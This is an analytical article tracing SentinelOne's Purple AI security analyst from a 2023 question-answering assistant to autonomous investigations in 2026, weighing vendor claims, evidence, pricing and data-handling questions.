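# Purple AI: SentinelOne's AI Security Analyst and the Automation of Security Operations

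## The plain-language assistant, April 2023 to September 2024

Purple AI is an AI security analyst from the US cybersecurity company SentinelOne. It uses large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to search an organization's security data, investigate possible attacks and respond to them. It runs inside the company's Singularity Platform. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* (2026) reported that since June 2026 Purple AI has been able to open an investigation, reach a conclusion and act on it without waiting for an analyst. Automatic actions must fall within policies that the customer approved beforehand, according to SentinelOne's product page, *Purple AI*.

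The first version did far less. It answered questions that an analyst typed, and the analyst decided what to ask and what to do about the answer.

### Security operations before the assistant

Purple AI's users work in a security operations center (SOC), the in-house or hired team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. They work from telemetry, the records of activity that computers, accounts and cloud services send to a security system, such as which programs started, which files they changed, and who logged in and from where. Detection tools scan these records and raise an alert when activity looks like an attack. Someone then triages the alerts, deciding which deserve attention and in what order. An alert that passes triage becomes an investigation, in which an analyst gathers evidence until they can tell whether it is a real attack or a false alarm. Ric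 Smith, then SentinelOne's chief product and technology officer, said in the press release announcing Purple AI's general availability that an average enterprise team gets more than 1,000 alerts a day, but he gave no source for the number (SentinelOne, 2024).

Analysts also do threat hunting, which means searching for attackers that no alert has reported. Hunts and investigations both depend on queries. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2024* (2024), Brett Taylor, a senior engineering director at SentinelOne, described how analysts do this work manually. The analyst receives a notification with indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a file's digital fingerprint or an internet address that attackers use. The analyst puts these into a query in PowerQuery, the language of SentinelOne's data store, reads the results, and writes the next query based on whatever looks odd.

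A query in PowerQuery resembles a small program. SentinelOne's *Adding Fit and Finish to Your PowerQueries Reports* gives a beginner's example that selects the records of one server, keeps two columns and uses `group count() by logfile` to count the records from each log file. To hunt a real attacker, an analyst has to know the syntax, what traces that attacker would leave and which fields would hold them. Taylor said that writing the query for a named criminal group could take even a senior analyst hours or days. This is a vendor's estimate of the labor its product saves, so it may be somewhat high.

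SentinelOne was known for endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on laptops and servers that records activity, flags attacks and can isolate the machine. By 2023 it had extended the same approach to cloud systems and user accounts, and it counted over 10,000 customers. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne integrates generative AI in its cyberthreat detection platform* (2023) explained that machine-learning models detected suspicious activity and that customers could roll an infected computer back to an earlier, clean state. The company kept its records in one data store, called DataSet, but querying them still took a specialist.

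### The launch of 24 April 2023

SentinelOne (2023) announced the product at the RSA Conference, a security industry event in San Francisco. The press release describes a "threat-hunting platform" that combines the company's existing neural networks with an LLM, but it doesn't use the name Purple AI. That name comes from the company's blog post, SentinelOne's *Purple AI*, and from an interview with Smith in CRN's *SentinelOne Unveils Generative AI-Powered Threat Hunting Tool* (2023). The product was in limited preview and customers could not yet buy it. The press release closed with the usual warning that unreleased products "may not be delivered on time or at all."

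SentinelOne's claim that the product was the first of its kind is hard to accept. Microsoft (2023) had introduced Security Copilot on 28 March, and *Introducing AI-powered investigation in Chronicle Security Operations* (Corde and Lichtenstein, 2023), published the same day as SentinelOne's launch, announced a Google tool that would turn plain-language questions into queries and summarize the results. Smith argued that Purple AI differed because it sat inside the SentinelOne console, while Microsoft's assistant was "sitting side-saddle" to its other products. This is convenient for analysts who work across many windows, but it is a difference in packaging more than capability.

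The launch material also promised more autonomy than the product had. SentinelOne's press release headline described technology that would "autonomously remediate attacks," but in every example in the blog post a person triggers the action. Forrester's *Generative AI Goes Mainstream In Security With Microsoft Security Copilot*, published on the day of Microsoft's announcement, had called "AI analysts" and the "autonomous SOC" false promises of security marketing. Forrester was not writing about Purple AI, but SentinelOne would soon use both phrases.

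### From a question to a notebook

An analyst starts by typing a question such as "Am I being targeted by FIN12?" (FIN12 is a criminal group). The software has to work out what the question implies, including which traces the group is known to leave, and write a PowerQuery to look for them. Smith told CRN that the product used several LLMs, some open-source and some proprietary, which the company would not name. SentinelOne trained its own models where they performed well and might use an outside service when a task needed a larger one. By June 2024, Taylor was describing a commercial LLM with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first looks up relevant material and gives it to the model along with the question.

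The query then runs against the data store, where records follow the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF). This shared format gives the same kind of fact the same field name, whichever product recorded it. Without it, a search for one user's logins would need different field names for each source, and the model would have many more chances to pick the wrong one.

Purple AI returns a table, a prose summary and a few suggested next questions. The analyst can pick one of these questions or type another. Purple AI saves the exchange in a private notebook, which colleagues can open and edit once the analyst shares it. SentinelOne's *Transform SecOps with Purple AI, Now Generally Available* describes senior analysts using notebooks to pass on their hunts, since a junior colleague can follow a series of plain questions more easily than a page of PowerQuery. Analysts who do not know where to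 begin can use "quick starts," one-click hunts that SentinelOne's staff prepared from recent threat intelligence.

In this sequence, the language model writes the query, an ordinary database search runs it, and the model describes the results. Analysts can often catch a mistake in the description because the table is beside it, but they may not notice a mistake in the query. If the model picks the wrong field, or searches the last day when the intrusion happened last week, the table can come back empty, as it would for a clean network, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that there was no intrusion.

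Purple AI displays the PowerQuery it has written, a feature SentinelOne's *Purple AI Datasheet* (2024) offered "for verification and analyst training." The feature is sensible, but it helps users catch a mistaken query only if they can read PowerQuery, and SentinelOne was selling the product partly to people who could not. Taylor told Infosecurity Magazine that "anyone can start threat hunting even with very limited security analysis skills," though a beginner might not notice that a query had missed its target. Taylor also said that retrieval lets the company "stop hallucinations," but gave no error rate.

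Microsoft had been candid on this point. Its first demonstration of Security Copilot included an answer that referred to Windows 9, a product that never existed. Forrester concluded that accuracy matters most where new analysts learn from the tool. It also noted that no query can find activity an organization does not log, however well the model writes the query.

SentinelOne also promised never to train Purple AI on customers' data. Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless reported that the company's algorithms "are then trained on that data lake," the store that holds customers' records. The most likely explanation is loose wording, since retrieval gives records to a model when a user asks a question and does not change the model. The promise covers only training, however. The model must still read a table to summarize it, including the user names and machine names, so a customer who cares about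 confidentiality also needs to know who operates the model. SentinelOne did not name its outside model suppliers in 2023 or 2024.

### SmoothOperator and "TheBorg"

The April 2023 blog post contains two worked examples that show where the software's work ended. One concerns SmoothOperator, a real attack then about a month old, in which someone had tampered with the installer of 3CXDesktopApp, a popular voice and video calling program. SentinelOne (2023) had seen a spike in detections from 22 March. The malware gathered details of the computer and its browser history, according to a government alert, NCSC New Zealand's *Supply Chain Attack against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023).

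In the example, an analyst asks, "Is my environment infected with SmoothOperator?" Purple AI returns a table and a summary, which show the malware on three machines, all at one company site. One of them, "TheEnterprise," has 22 detections, the latest a few hours old.

After this report, the model adds its interpretation that the pattern may point to a larger attack. It also interprets the repeated detections as a sign that the malware may be "persistent," meaning that it keeps its access to the machine. The inference about persistence is shaky because SentinelOne's software was blocking the tampered installers and quarantining them by default, so the 22 detections could also mean that the malware failed to run 22 times. The analyst has to find out which, and the example includes a relevant follow-up question about persistent events on "TheEnterprise." Another is about who was using the affected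 machines and where those people had logged in from, according to Okta, a service that manages employees' logins.

Purple AI might then suggest suspending an Okta account, forcing a password reset or disconnecting the machines from the network. The analyst decides whether to take each action, which requires a single click. That decision involves facts outside the telemetry, because disconnecting a server to stop malware also interrupts whatever the server was doing for the business.

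In the other example, Purple AI explains an alert that the platform has already raised. On a Windows server called "TheBorg," an unsigned program on a user's desktop, "ResistanceIsFutile.exe," started PowerShell, Microsoft's tool for running commands. PowerShell then forced every computer in the company's domain to refresh its Group Policy, the settings that administrators manage centrally. Purple AI lists 127 indicators of reconnaissance and 16 of evasion, counts the files that changed, and names the user, "jeanluc." It describes the activity as "potentially malicious" and recommends that analysts investigate further.

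The summary saves reading time but doesn't establish whether the activity is malicious. Administrators routinely force Group Policy refreshes, so the answer depends largely on whether "jeanluc" is an administrator and whether anyone had planned the change. The summary includes neither fact, but an analyst could find out both with one phone call.

### General availability and the 80 percent claim

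SentinelOne moved Purple AI from preview to sales in stages. Its chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, told investors on 5 December 2023 that it had begun selling the product to select customers, according to Insider Monkey's *SentinelOne, Inc. (NYSE:S) Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). One was a large enterprise that had just replaced Splunk, a rival log-search product, after 15 years. Purple AI became generally available in all regions on 9 April 2024, eight days after Microsoft's assistant went on sale.

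The headline figure on launch day was 80 percent, but its meaning varied between documents. SentinelOne wrote in its press release that early adopters "report executing hunts 80 percent faster," and in its blog post that they "perceived" hunting as 80 percent faster. In the datasheet, the company extended the claim to "threat hunting & investigations." SecurityBrief New Zealand reported the figure as "up to" 80 percent, which made it a maximum rather than a typical result.

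The word "perceived" indicates that SentinelOne asked users for their impression and did not time them. According to the blog post, 78 percent of "those surveyed" found notebooks very or extremely helpful, so some kind of survey took place, but the company did not disclose how many people responded, what they were asked or how they were chosen. It does not appear to have published the survey anywhere else. The phrase "80 percent faster" is also ambiguous. If a hunt used to take an hour, it could now take 12 minutes (80 percent less time) or 33 minutes (1.8 times the speed).

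Techzine's *Purple AI takes SentinelOne platform to the next level* noted that nobody could tell how much time Purple AI saved in absolute terms without knowing how long hunts took before, and that SentinelOne had chosen the early adopters itself. Techzine still welcomed the product, arguing that every gain counts in security.

Microsoft used a better method, a randomized controlled trial, to test its own assistant. When it announced the product's general release, it reported that experienced analysts using the tool were 22 percent faster and 7 percent more accurate than a control group. Microsoft's own economists ran the trial, and it covered a different product and different tasks, so the results don't disprove SentinelOne's 80 percent figure. They do make it look high for skilled staff. SentinelOne published nothing on accuracy, which matters for a search tool because a user whose search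 wrongly returns an empty table in ten seconds will also remember the hunt as fast.

Customer testimony is thin, but it shows how one trained analyst used Purple AI. Ryan Mason, an incident response analyst at the energy equipment maker NOV, said in the press release that notebooks saved him time building and organizing queries, and that he could fine-tune the prepared ones. Having Purple AI draft queries that a trained analyst could check was probably the safest use of the product at the time. NOV's security chief said it had reduced the team's response time but gave no figure.

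SentinelOne planned a public test of the opposite case, a 30-minute "Man vs Machine" contest at the Infosecurity Europe fair in London in June 2024. A skilled analyst writing PowerQuery would race a customer or SentinelOne salesperson using Purple AI in a hunt for the same simulated attacker. Such a contest can demonstrate speed on a case the vendor has prepared, but it is weak evidence of how an untrained user would handle a question whose answer nobody in the room knows.

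Some of what the company had promised in 2023 was also still missing. The launch blog post offered answers to any question "in any language," but in Taylor's June 2024 account, users asked in English. SentinelOne's *New Possibilities with Purple AI*, an undated post whose sample questions concern late December 2024, announced support for other languages, but only in early access. The same post lists Okta among newly supported log sources, though the SmoothOperator example had included a check of Okta logins some twenty months earlier. The company advertised searches of "native and partner data" at general availability, but Taylor said two months later that analysis of data beyond the EDR product, such as cloud logs from Amazon and Microsoft, was still to come.

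Outside analysts did not catch these gaps. The most detailed assessment that spring was *SentinelOne Purple AI Updates* (McDowell, 2024), a NAND Research note on SentinelOne's announcements at that year's RSA Conference. McDowell raised the question of trust in automated decisions and relied largely on Smith's answer, which was that users see an audit trail and can accept or reject each recommendation. He reported no test of the product, and concluded that SentinelOne was "leading the way." His firm sells research and custom work to technology vendors. The web version of the note, NAND Research's *Research Note* (2024), discloses that the firm's clients may include companies McDowell discusses, and that he held no shares in any of them.

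McDowell also wrote that Purple AI had already changed from an assistant into an "autonomous analyst" that no longer just responds to commands. But a month later, Taylor told Infosecurity Magazine that this was something his team wanted to build: "let the tool come to you, instead of you querying it."

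## From answering questions to investigating alerts, October 2024 to March 2026

For Purple AI to work without waiting for an analyst's question, it had to automate two jobs that its first version had left to people, choosing which alerts to look at and investigating them. SentinelOne announced features for both in October 2024 at OneCon, its customer conference. Automated triage became generally available about six months later, and automated investigation seventeen months after the announcement.

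### Auto Triage and Auto Investigate

Auto-Alert Triage, later called Auto Triage, compares each new alert with thousands of similar, anonymized ones. In its press release, SentinelOne (2024) said the feature would list the alerts that most deserved attention under "Alerts to Investigate." An analyst could start from this list instead of the full queue, but still had to work out what had happened in each case. The feature was not finished at the time. SentinelOne's account of the conference, *Driving Advancement in Cybersecurity*, described the comparison as something the feature would do in the future, and Techzine's *SentinelOne further delivers on Purple AI promise with new Athena release* reported in April 2025 that Auto Triage would become generally available that week.

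Auto-Investigations would take a prioritized alert, list the steps for investigating it, carry them out and recommend a verdict, saving the evidence in a notebook. The analyst would then check the verdict and decide on a response.

According to the press release, customers could "now" use Purple AI this way, but that is hard to reconcile with SentinelOne's other statements. In May 2024 the company listed "24/7 Auto-investigations" among features "demonstrated and in use today," yet in November 2025 it still labeled its one-click investigations a preview. Some customers may have had a narrower version in between. But Chris Corde, SentinelOne's chief product officer, later told MSSP Alert that before the company launched what it calls Agentic Investigations, customers relied on fixed playbooks or had people investigate manually.

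The company also introduced Singularity Hyperautomation, a tool for building automated workflows without writing code. It came with more than 100 integrations and dozens of prebuilt workflows for problems such as ransomware. Techzine's *SentinelOne wants to make the autonomous SOC a reality* (2024) explained that an AI analyst needs such a tool because even excellent analyses create too much work if a person has to act on every one.

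Techzine's writer also tried the contest between PowerQuery experts and less skilled users with Purple AI, and won. But SentinelOne had prepared scripts for the challenges, so the Purple AI side did not have to think of its own questions. The writer judged that an expert would begin searching much sooner if both sides started from scratch, and that Purple AI was not for complete beginners. SentinelOne had earlier claimed that anyone could start threat hunting with it.

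### How other analysts' judgments rank an alert

Auto Triage depends on similarity analysis, which Techzine described under an earlier name, Global Alert Similarity. The software finds past alerts that resemble a new one and checks how analysts judged them. If the analysts usually found a real attack, the new alert moves up the list. SentinelOne also uses the analysis to separate common alerts from novel ones and to show how other teams handled similar cases.

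A related feature, Community Verdict, indicates which alerts to prioritize. SentinelOne trained it on investigations by Wayfinder, its managed security service, whose staff monitor customers' systems around the clock. Judgments from other analysts who use the platform refine it.

This saves work because many alerts are repeats. If a routine software update triggers the same alert at hundreds of companies, the later companies can use what the first few found. But an action that is harmless at most companies can be an attack at one. The Group Policy refresh on "TheBorg," from SentinelOne's 2023 example, might rank low because analysts elsewhere had dismissed similar refreshes as routine, even if nobody at that company had planned this one.

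Even a ranking that is usually right will still leave some attacks at the bottom of the list. Suppose a team gets 300 similar alerts a month, and 99 percent of past alerts like them were false alarms. Ranking them all low would be wrong about three times a month. An attacker who knows which behavior analysts usually dismiss can try to imitate it to get a low ranking.

Software that exists at only one company causes the opposite problem. In November 2026, two reviewers on SentinelOne's page in Amazon's cloud marketplace complained of false positives from internal scripts, and one also named custom software and administrators' tools. They were reviewing the endpoint product's detections, not Purple AI's ranking. Still, other companies' experience is least useful for alerts like these, because no other company runs the same scripts.

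The Community Verdict may also reinforce its own mistakes. If analysts see it before they decide, and their decisions then refine it, some may agree with an early mistake partly because the verdict influenced them. Ten matching judgments would then be weaker evidence than ten independent ones. The Wayfinder investigations are probably better evidence, since Wayfinder's staff investigate alerts for a living, but SentinelOne's product page gives no error rate for the feature.

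### Athena

SentinelOne (2025) announced the "Athena" release of Purple AI at the RSA Conference in April 2025 and promised that it would automate "the end-to-end work of triaging, investigating, and responding to threats." The same press release says that the company "sets course for delivering" such a platform, wording that describes a plan. Only one part of the release, Auto Triage, went on general sale that week, and people still had to investigate the alerts it put at the top of their lists. Techzine called end-to-end operation "the idea and the goal," and SecurityWeek saw Athena as another step in gradual automation.

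Athena was also supposed to make Purple AI work with other vendors' security information and event management (SIEM) systems, which collect and search logs from many sources. Purple AI had been built around SentinelOne's own data store. If this worked, a company with years of logs in a rival's system could use the assistant without moving them, and SentinelOne could sell it to companies that did not want to replace their SIEM.

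### An investigation in one click

In November 2025, SentinelOne previewed three features that covered most of the remaining work, according to its *AI Security Defined* (2025). One ran a full investigation after a single click, another connected investigations to Hyperautomation, and the third proposed new detection rules. The company described the change as a move to "AI work approved by humans."

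The following example applies SentinelOne's description to the alert on "TheBorg" to show how this is meant to work. It is not a recorded case.

When the analyst clicks, Purple AI reads the alert about the unsigned program that forced the refresh. It generates a hypothesis, perhaps that someone has stolen the "jeanluc" account and is using it to spread a malicious setting. Then it looks for evidence, for example by checking where the program came from, whether it appears on other machines and when "jeanluc" last logged in.

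Suppose Purple AI finds that the account logged in from an unfamiliar address an hour before the program appeared. Unlike a fixed playbook, which would continue with its next step, Purple AI can set the server aside and look at everything else the account touched that day. If the customer has approved the workflow in advance, it can also ask a person a question over Slack, the workplace messaging service. This could replace the phone call that the 2023 version left to the analyst. The workflow needs to ask the right person, though, because an attacker who has taken over the "jeanluc" account might also be able to answer messages sent to its owner.

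Purple AI then arranges the evidence in a timeline, estimates how far the attack reached and gives a verdict. SentinelOne's *The Agentic SOC* lists the possible verdicts as true positive, false positive and unknown. For a true positive, Purple AI might propose suspending the account and isolating the server, using Hyperautomation workflows that the customer has already approved. It might also suggest a rule to detect the same behavior, which the analyst can create with a click.

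SentinelOne made one-click investigations generally available on 23 March 2026 to customers with the Purple AI Analyst license (SentinelOne, 2026). The announcement does not mention the rule-creation feature. An analyst still had to start each investigation, but the software now chose the questions, which had been the analyst's main job in 2023. Investigations that start automatically followed in June.

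That change makes errors harder to see. An analyst who typed one question could compare one query with one table. An investigation may involve many queries, and one wrong query can misdirect the rest. If each of ten queries had a 97 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten would be right only 74 percent of the time. Later evidence can expose an earlier mistake. The investigation record also lets an analyst check every step, but doing so uses up some of the time the feature saves.

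The company was also unclear about when a person approves the response. Its March announcement described verdicts that "instantly trigger" remediation while keeping an analyst in the loop. In a more precise datasheet from the same month, SentinelOne says that responses run only within policies the customer has already approved or with explicit authorization. When a response runs under one of those policies, the customer may have approved it months before the alert.

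### Access for customers' own AI agents

Customers who build their own AI agents can also connect them to the platform through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking AI models to outside tools and data. SentinelOne's *AI Security Realized* (2025) listed the Purple AI MCP server as generally available in November 2025, while the investigation features were still in preview.

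*Purple AI MCP Server* (2026), an entry in the security company Tenable's directory, lists 20 tools. An agent can use one to ask Purple AI a question and another to run a PowerQuery directly. The rest retrieve alerts, known software vulnerabilities, faulty settings and lists of a customer's devices and accounts. A customer might ask an agent in Claude or Cursor which machines with a new alert also have an unpatched vulnerability.

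The server is read-only, so an agent cannot use it to close an alert, isolate a machine or change anything else in the SentinelOne account. This limits the damage from a mistake, but an attacker could still use the server to read a list of a company's unpatched weaknesses. The server doesn't check who is connecting to it, so SentinelOne tells customers who make it reachable over a network to put it behind a system that controls access. The read-only limit applies only to this server, and a customer could give the same agent other tools that make changes.

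SentinelOne publishes the code on GitHub under an open-source license and maintains it with outside contributors. Tenable notes that it is "not a formal SentinelOne product," so customers who plan to depend on it should check what support they would get.

### What the sales figures count

In late 2024, PYMNTS's *SentinelOne’s Purple AI Security Suite Doubles Reach as Cyberthreats Grow* reported that Purple AI had doubled its reach and described a deal to bundle it with Lenovo's new business PCs. A year later, SentinelOne was telling investors what share of the licenses it sold each quarter included Purple AI. This share, called the attach rate, passed 40 percent in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to *S Q3 2026 Earnings*, and 50 percent in the next quarter.

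This is fast growth for a product that had been generally available for less than two years, but the attach rate counts licenses sold, whether or not customers use them. It also covers only that quarter's sales, so the 50 percent figure does not mean that half of SentinelOne's customers had Purple AI.

Bundling makes the 40 percent rate harder to interpret. A June 2025 SentinelOne datasheet divides Purple AI into two tiers. The basic tier, Foundations, came with the Complete, Commercial and Enterprise packages and with the company's SIEM. The higher tier, SOC Analyst, came with Enterprise and cost extra with Complete or Commercial. Weingarten, the chief executive, told investors that the rate was "only for the base capability," but this does not settle whether it included bundled licenses. If it did, some of the growth could reflect customers choosing larger packages for other reasons.

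There is some better evidence that customers were paying for Purple AI. Weingarten said it was the second-largest contributor to new business outside endpoint security, after data products, and one reason recurring revenue per customer had reached a record. He gave no revenue figure for Purple AI alone. Both quarters also ended before one-click investigations went on general sale, so the sales show demand for the assistant, and perhaps for what SentinelOne had promised, but not whether customers were satisfied with the finished investigation tool.

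### The IDC study

SentinelOne's main evidence that Purple AI works is an April 2025 study by IDC, a market research firm. According to SentinelOne's summary (2025), customers identified threats 63 percent faster and remediated them 55 percent faster. The summary also reports a 338 percent return over three years, payback in four months and a 60 percent lower likelihood of a breach. *IDC Business Value of Purple AI*, a second SentinelOne summary, adds that security teams were 38 percent more efficient.

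SentinelOne does not state in these summaries who paid for the study, how many customers IDC interviewed or how they were chosen. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), SentinelOne's announcement of a webinar with IDC's Chris Kissel, says only that the insights came from "customers across a variety of industries." SentinelOne probably paid, since its competitor CrowdStrike disclosed that it had sponsored the same type of IDC study, for which IDC interviewed CrowdStrike customers. That study found a 441 percent return over three years and, like SentinelOne's, payback in four months. Sponsorship does not make the numbers wrong, but a vendor that helps choose the customers has little reason to suggest dissatisfied ones.

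The three-year return must be at least partly a projection, because SentinelOne had been selling Purple AI for well under two years. By the usual definition, a 338 percent return means that each dollar spent brings back that dollar plus $3.38. Much of that gain would depend on how IDC valued analysts' time and breaches that did not happen.

The breach figure is the weakest, because serious breaches are too rare for a change in their frequency to be detectable in a small group of customers. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, and Purple AI cuts this to 4 percent. Ten such companies would have a 35 percent chance of a year with no breaches if none of them used Purple AI, and a 66 percent chance if all of them did, so a year without breaches would be weak evidence that the product works. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the conventional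 5 percent risk of a false finding, a researcher would need to follow roughly 280 companies with the product and 280 without it for a year. The two groups would also need to be alike in other ways, since companies that buy Purple AI may be improving the rest of their security too.

Interviews can show which tasks customers think have become quicker, and customers who keep records may be able to say by how much. But customers can mostly provide only opinions about the likelihood of a breach, or estimates for a financial model. Interviews are much too weak as evidence to support the claim "Reduces breach risk by 60%."

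The study also predates the feature it is now used to promote. When IDC published it, Auto Triage was just reaching general availability and one-click investigations were almost a year away. SentinelOne's March 2026 datasheet cites the 55 percent figure in a passage about investigations that trigger automated workflows, but that feature went on general sale only that month, so the customers IDC studied could not have been describing it.

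A controlled comparison would be more informative. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gave analysts two test alerts to investigate, some with AI assistance and some without. Those with AI were 45 to 61 percent faster and 22 to 29 percent more accurate. The study was not about Purple AI, but it measured both speed and accuracy on the same tasks. SentinelOne's summaries of the IDC study report no such measurements.

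Individual customers offer some support for the claim that Purple AI saves time. Chris Keast, who runs cyber defense at Yahoo, says on the product page that it increases the pace of threat hunting, but gives no number. The most specific testimonial is from Rod Goldsmith of the zipper maker YKK Americas, who told SentinelOne that Purple AI saved "between 40% and 50% of the time to investigate incidents." This is plausible because he credits it with identifying the systems and users involved in an alert, which is slow to do by hand.

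It is hard to know how much of the saving came from Purple AI. In its case study, *YKK Zips Up Its Global Supply Chain with AI-Powered Protection* (2026), SentinelOne says that YKK had replaced two older security products that performed poorly in its tests, and that SentinelOne's own staff often handle YKK's alerts. The only saving SentinelOne gives in hours, about four a week, came from using the wider platform to find and secure unprotected systems. SentinelOne dated the study 21 February 2026, a month before one-click investigations became generally available.

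## Investigations that start without an analyst, June to December 2026

With one-click investigation, an analyst still had to notice an alert and start the work. On 17 June 2026, SentinelOne removed that step with Agentic Investigation, which it calls "zero-click" because the software starts investigating on its own. SentinelOne announced a free trial for "all customers," but its pricing terms limited the trial to eligible buyers of two endpoint packages, Complete and Commercial.

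SentinelOne argued that investigation, rather than detection, now holds security teams back. In MSSP Alert's *SentinelOne brings Purple AI agentic investigation Into the SOC*, chief product officer Chris Corde said that manually investigating a critical alert took 20 to 30 minutes, "assuming someone got to it at all," and that critical alerts waited on nights and weekends.

### What starts an investigation

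Accounts differ on what triggers an investigation. In its press release, SentinelOne wrote only that Purple AI acts when a threat crosses "a defined threshold." SiliconANGLE reported that the customer sets this threshold, while Techzine called it preset. In its more detailed launch blog post, SentinelOne explained that an investigation starts when machine-learning models running on the customer's own computers flag a new EDR alert as "Critical and Malicious." The pricing terms likewise refer to "eligible" alerts. At launch, then, SentinelOne almost certainly set the threshold, and customers chose whether to switch the feature on and where it ran.

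Endpoint alerts with lower ratings did not start an investigation automatically, and neither did alerts about suspicious logins or cloud servers. The alert on "TheBorg" from the 2023 example might not have qualified either, since Purple AI labeled that activity only "potentially malicious." Analysts could still start investigations of such alerts by hand. This trigger is narrower than SentinelOne's advertising suggests. *Investigations That Run Themselves. Answers in Seconds, Not Hours*, a marketing page, says that Purple AI "autonomously triages every alert."

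On 3 August, SentinelOne announced a way to start an investigation from any point in a Hyperautomation workflow, which would let customers write their own triggers. The company expected general availability later that quarter.

### From evidence to verdict

Once an investigation starts, it works much like the one-click version. Purple AI runs threat hunts, queries the affected machine's records and combines them with records from user accounts, cloud services and other vendors' products. Analysts can watch the investigation in the console. The investigation ends with one of the same three verdicts: true positive, false positive or unknown.

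When Purple AI returns an "unknown" verdict, a person has to decide, so the work the feature saves depends partly on how often that happens. Every verdict comes with a record of the steps behind it, but the record does little to reveal a query that Purple AI should have run and didn't. To notice a missing query, the analyst has to think through the investigation independently, which is the work the feature was meant to take over.

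### What people still control

SentinelOne wrote in the launch release that the feature "detects, investigates, verifies, and responds to threats without human dependencies." It also promised that analysts "keep full visibility and control." These claims are consistent only if they refer to different steps. Nobody has to approve the start of an investigation, the searches or the verdict, but the customer has control over the response.

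An administrator chooses whether Purple AI waits for an analyst to approve each action or responds under a policy the customer has already set. Under such a policy, the whole sequence does run "without human dependencies", but "control" then means writing the rules beforehand and reversing mistakes afterward. SentinelOne said in August that customers can override every AI-driven action. A customer can easily reconnect a laptop that was disconnected by mistake, but its owner will still have lost the hours it was offline.

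The August announcement also included "LLM Actions," in which a language model reads the findings and picks the next step in a workflow. The model therefore makes some choices that the workflow's author used to make. Under SentinelOne's standard license, the *Solutions Addendum*, customers still bear "full responsibility" for the results when they configure the platform to change, export or delete data automatically.

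Approval settings are less useful when Purple AI mistakes a real threat for a false positive. There is then no response for anyone to approve, and a busy analyst has a reason to move on. To find such mistakes, a team has to review some of the alerts that Purple AI has dismissed.

### Three model families and the customer's data

Purple AI runs these investigations with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and SentinelOne's own Ultraviolet models. At launch, the company did not explain which model does what. It described Ultraviolet as built on "petabytes of real security telemetry" but did not say whose. SentinelOne had promised never to train Purple AI on customer data, so customers might reasonably ask where the telemetry came from.

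SentinelOne also claimed that "no data leaves the platform." This is hard to take literally, because Claude and GPT have to receive records to interpret them. In October 2026, SentinelOne named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon as providers of "LLM Hosting" in its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data on its behalf. That list does not match providers to products, but in a 2024 version SentinelOne placed Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon under a "Purple AI" heading. SentinelOne therefore named suppliers on its legal pages that it had left out of its early marketing.

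The claim probably means that customers don't have to export their records to a separate product, and that outside models work under SentinelOne's contracts. But the records may reach the models by different routes. In October 2024, SentinelOne said it would let customers run Purple AI on models such as Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service in which Amazon hosts other companies' models. Techzine reported in *AWS and SentinelOne offer Purple AI on Amazon Bedrock* that SentinelOne would also load its own models there, and guessed that these were the Ultraviolet models. So even a "proprietary" model may run on Amazon's computers. Anthropic's separate entry in the 2026 list suggests that some records go to Anthropic directly.

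The country where data is processed also matters. The list describes it as "dependent upon customer configuration" for Anthropic and OpenAI, while Amazon and Google host models in the United States. A customer with strict confidentiality rules should also ask how long each provider keeps the records.

### Paying by the investigation

SiliconANGLE reported at launch that the trial would run through 15 August, but SentinelOne's pricing terms give 6 September as the end date. After that, customers pay with Singularity Credits, the unit SentinelOne uses to charge for AI work across its platform.

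Each investigation costs 80 credits, whatever it finds. At the list price of $3.60 for ten credits, an investigation costs $28.80, or $43.20 in the most expensive cloud region listed. Resellers set their own prices. SentinelOne's *Pricing & Packages* lists the Complete package at $179.99 per endpoint a year, so six investigations at $28.80 each cost almost as much as protecting one laptop for a year.

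An investigation that saves the 20 to 30 minutes Corde claimed pays for itself in labor only if an analyst's time costs at least $58 to $86 an hour, not counting the time spent reviewing the verdict. The better reason to buy it is to cover alerts that nobody would have examined, for which even an imperfect investigation may be a large improvement. SentinelOne said in August that Purple AI was investigating nearly three times as many alerts as analysts reach by hand.

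Paying per investigation also gives customers a reason to leave some alerts uninvestigated. For a team with 1,000 alerts a day, investigating all of them would cost about $10.5 million a year at list price. In principle, a customer should investigate an alert whenever the chance that it is a real attack, multiplied by the loss that early discovery would prevent, exceeds the $28.80 price. An alert with a one-in-1,000 chance of being real is therefore worth investigating if early discovery would save more than $28,800, which is plausible for a serious intrusion. But the customer has to estimate that chance before the investigation, and a customer with a fixed budget will usually choose the alerts that already look worst.

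SentinelOne has the opposite incentive because it earns money each time Purple AI investigates an alert. It also defines which alerts are eligible, so customers should watch for changes in the criteria.

SentinelOne offers spending controls. A customer who signs up with one click gets a monthly maximum based on its recent eligible alerts. The maximum is at least 1,500 credits, enough for 18 investigations. By default, SentinelOne bills for use above the maximum, but customers who want a hard limit can turn this off.

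Automatic investigations also have a daily cap, which Corde told MSSP Alert depends on the customer's number of endpoints and volume of threats. When a customer reaches the cap, automatic investigations pause until the next calendar day unless the customer asks for more capacity. This prevents surprise bills, but it could also stop investigations during an outbreak that sets off hundreds of critical alerts. SentinelOne had advertised the feature partly for such surges. An attacker might also set off noisy alerts on purpose to use up the day's allowance.

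### Singularity ASOC and the October figures

At its OneCon conference in October 2026, SentinelOne launched Singularity ASOC (autonomous security operations center). The platform combines automatic investigation and response with the company's SIEM and its tools for managing security data. Chief executive Tomer Weingarten also described plans to let companies that are not SentinelOne customers connect their alerts and have Purple AI query their data where it is already stored. SentinelOne had made a similar promise about rival SIEM systems in the Athena release eighteen months earlier.

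The fullest account of the system's performance so far is Weingarten's interview with Alspach (2026), *SentinelOne CEO Tomer Weingarten On Autonomous SOC AI*. He said that more than 5,000 customers had enabled automatic investigation and that it covered "each and every alert they have." SentinelOne's own August figure of more than 8,500 investigations a day makes the second claim very unlikely. That is fewer than two a day per customer across 5,000 customers, or fewer than four if only half of them had enabled it by August. Either number is reasonable for critical endpoint alerts but far too low for all alerts.

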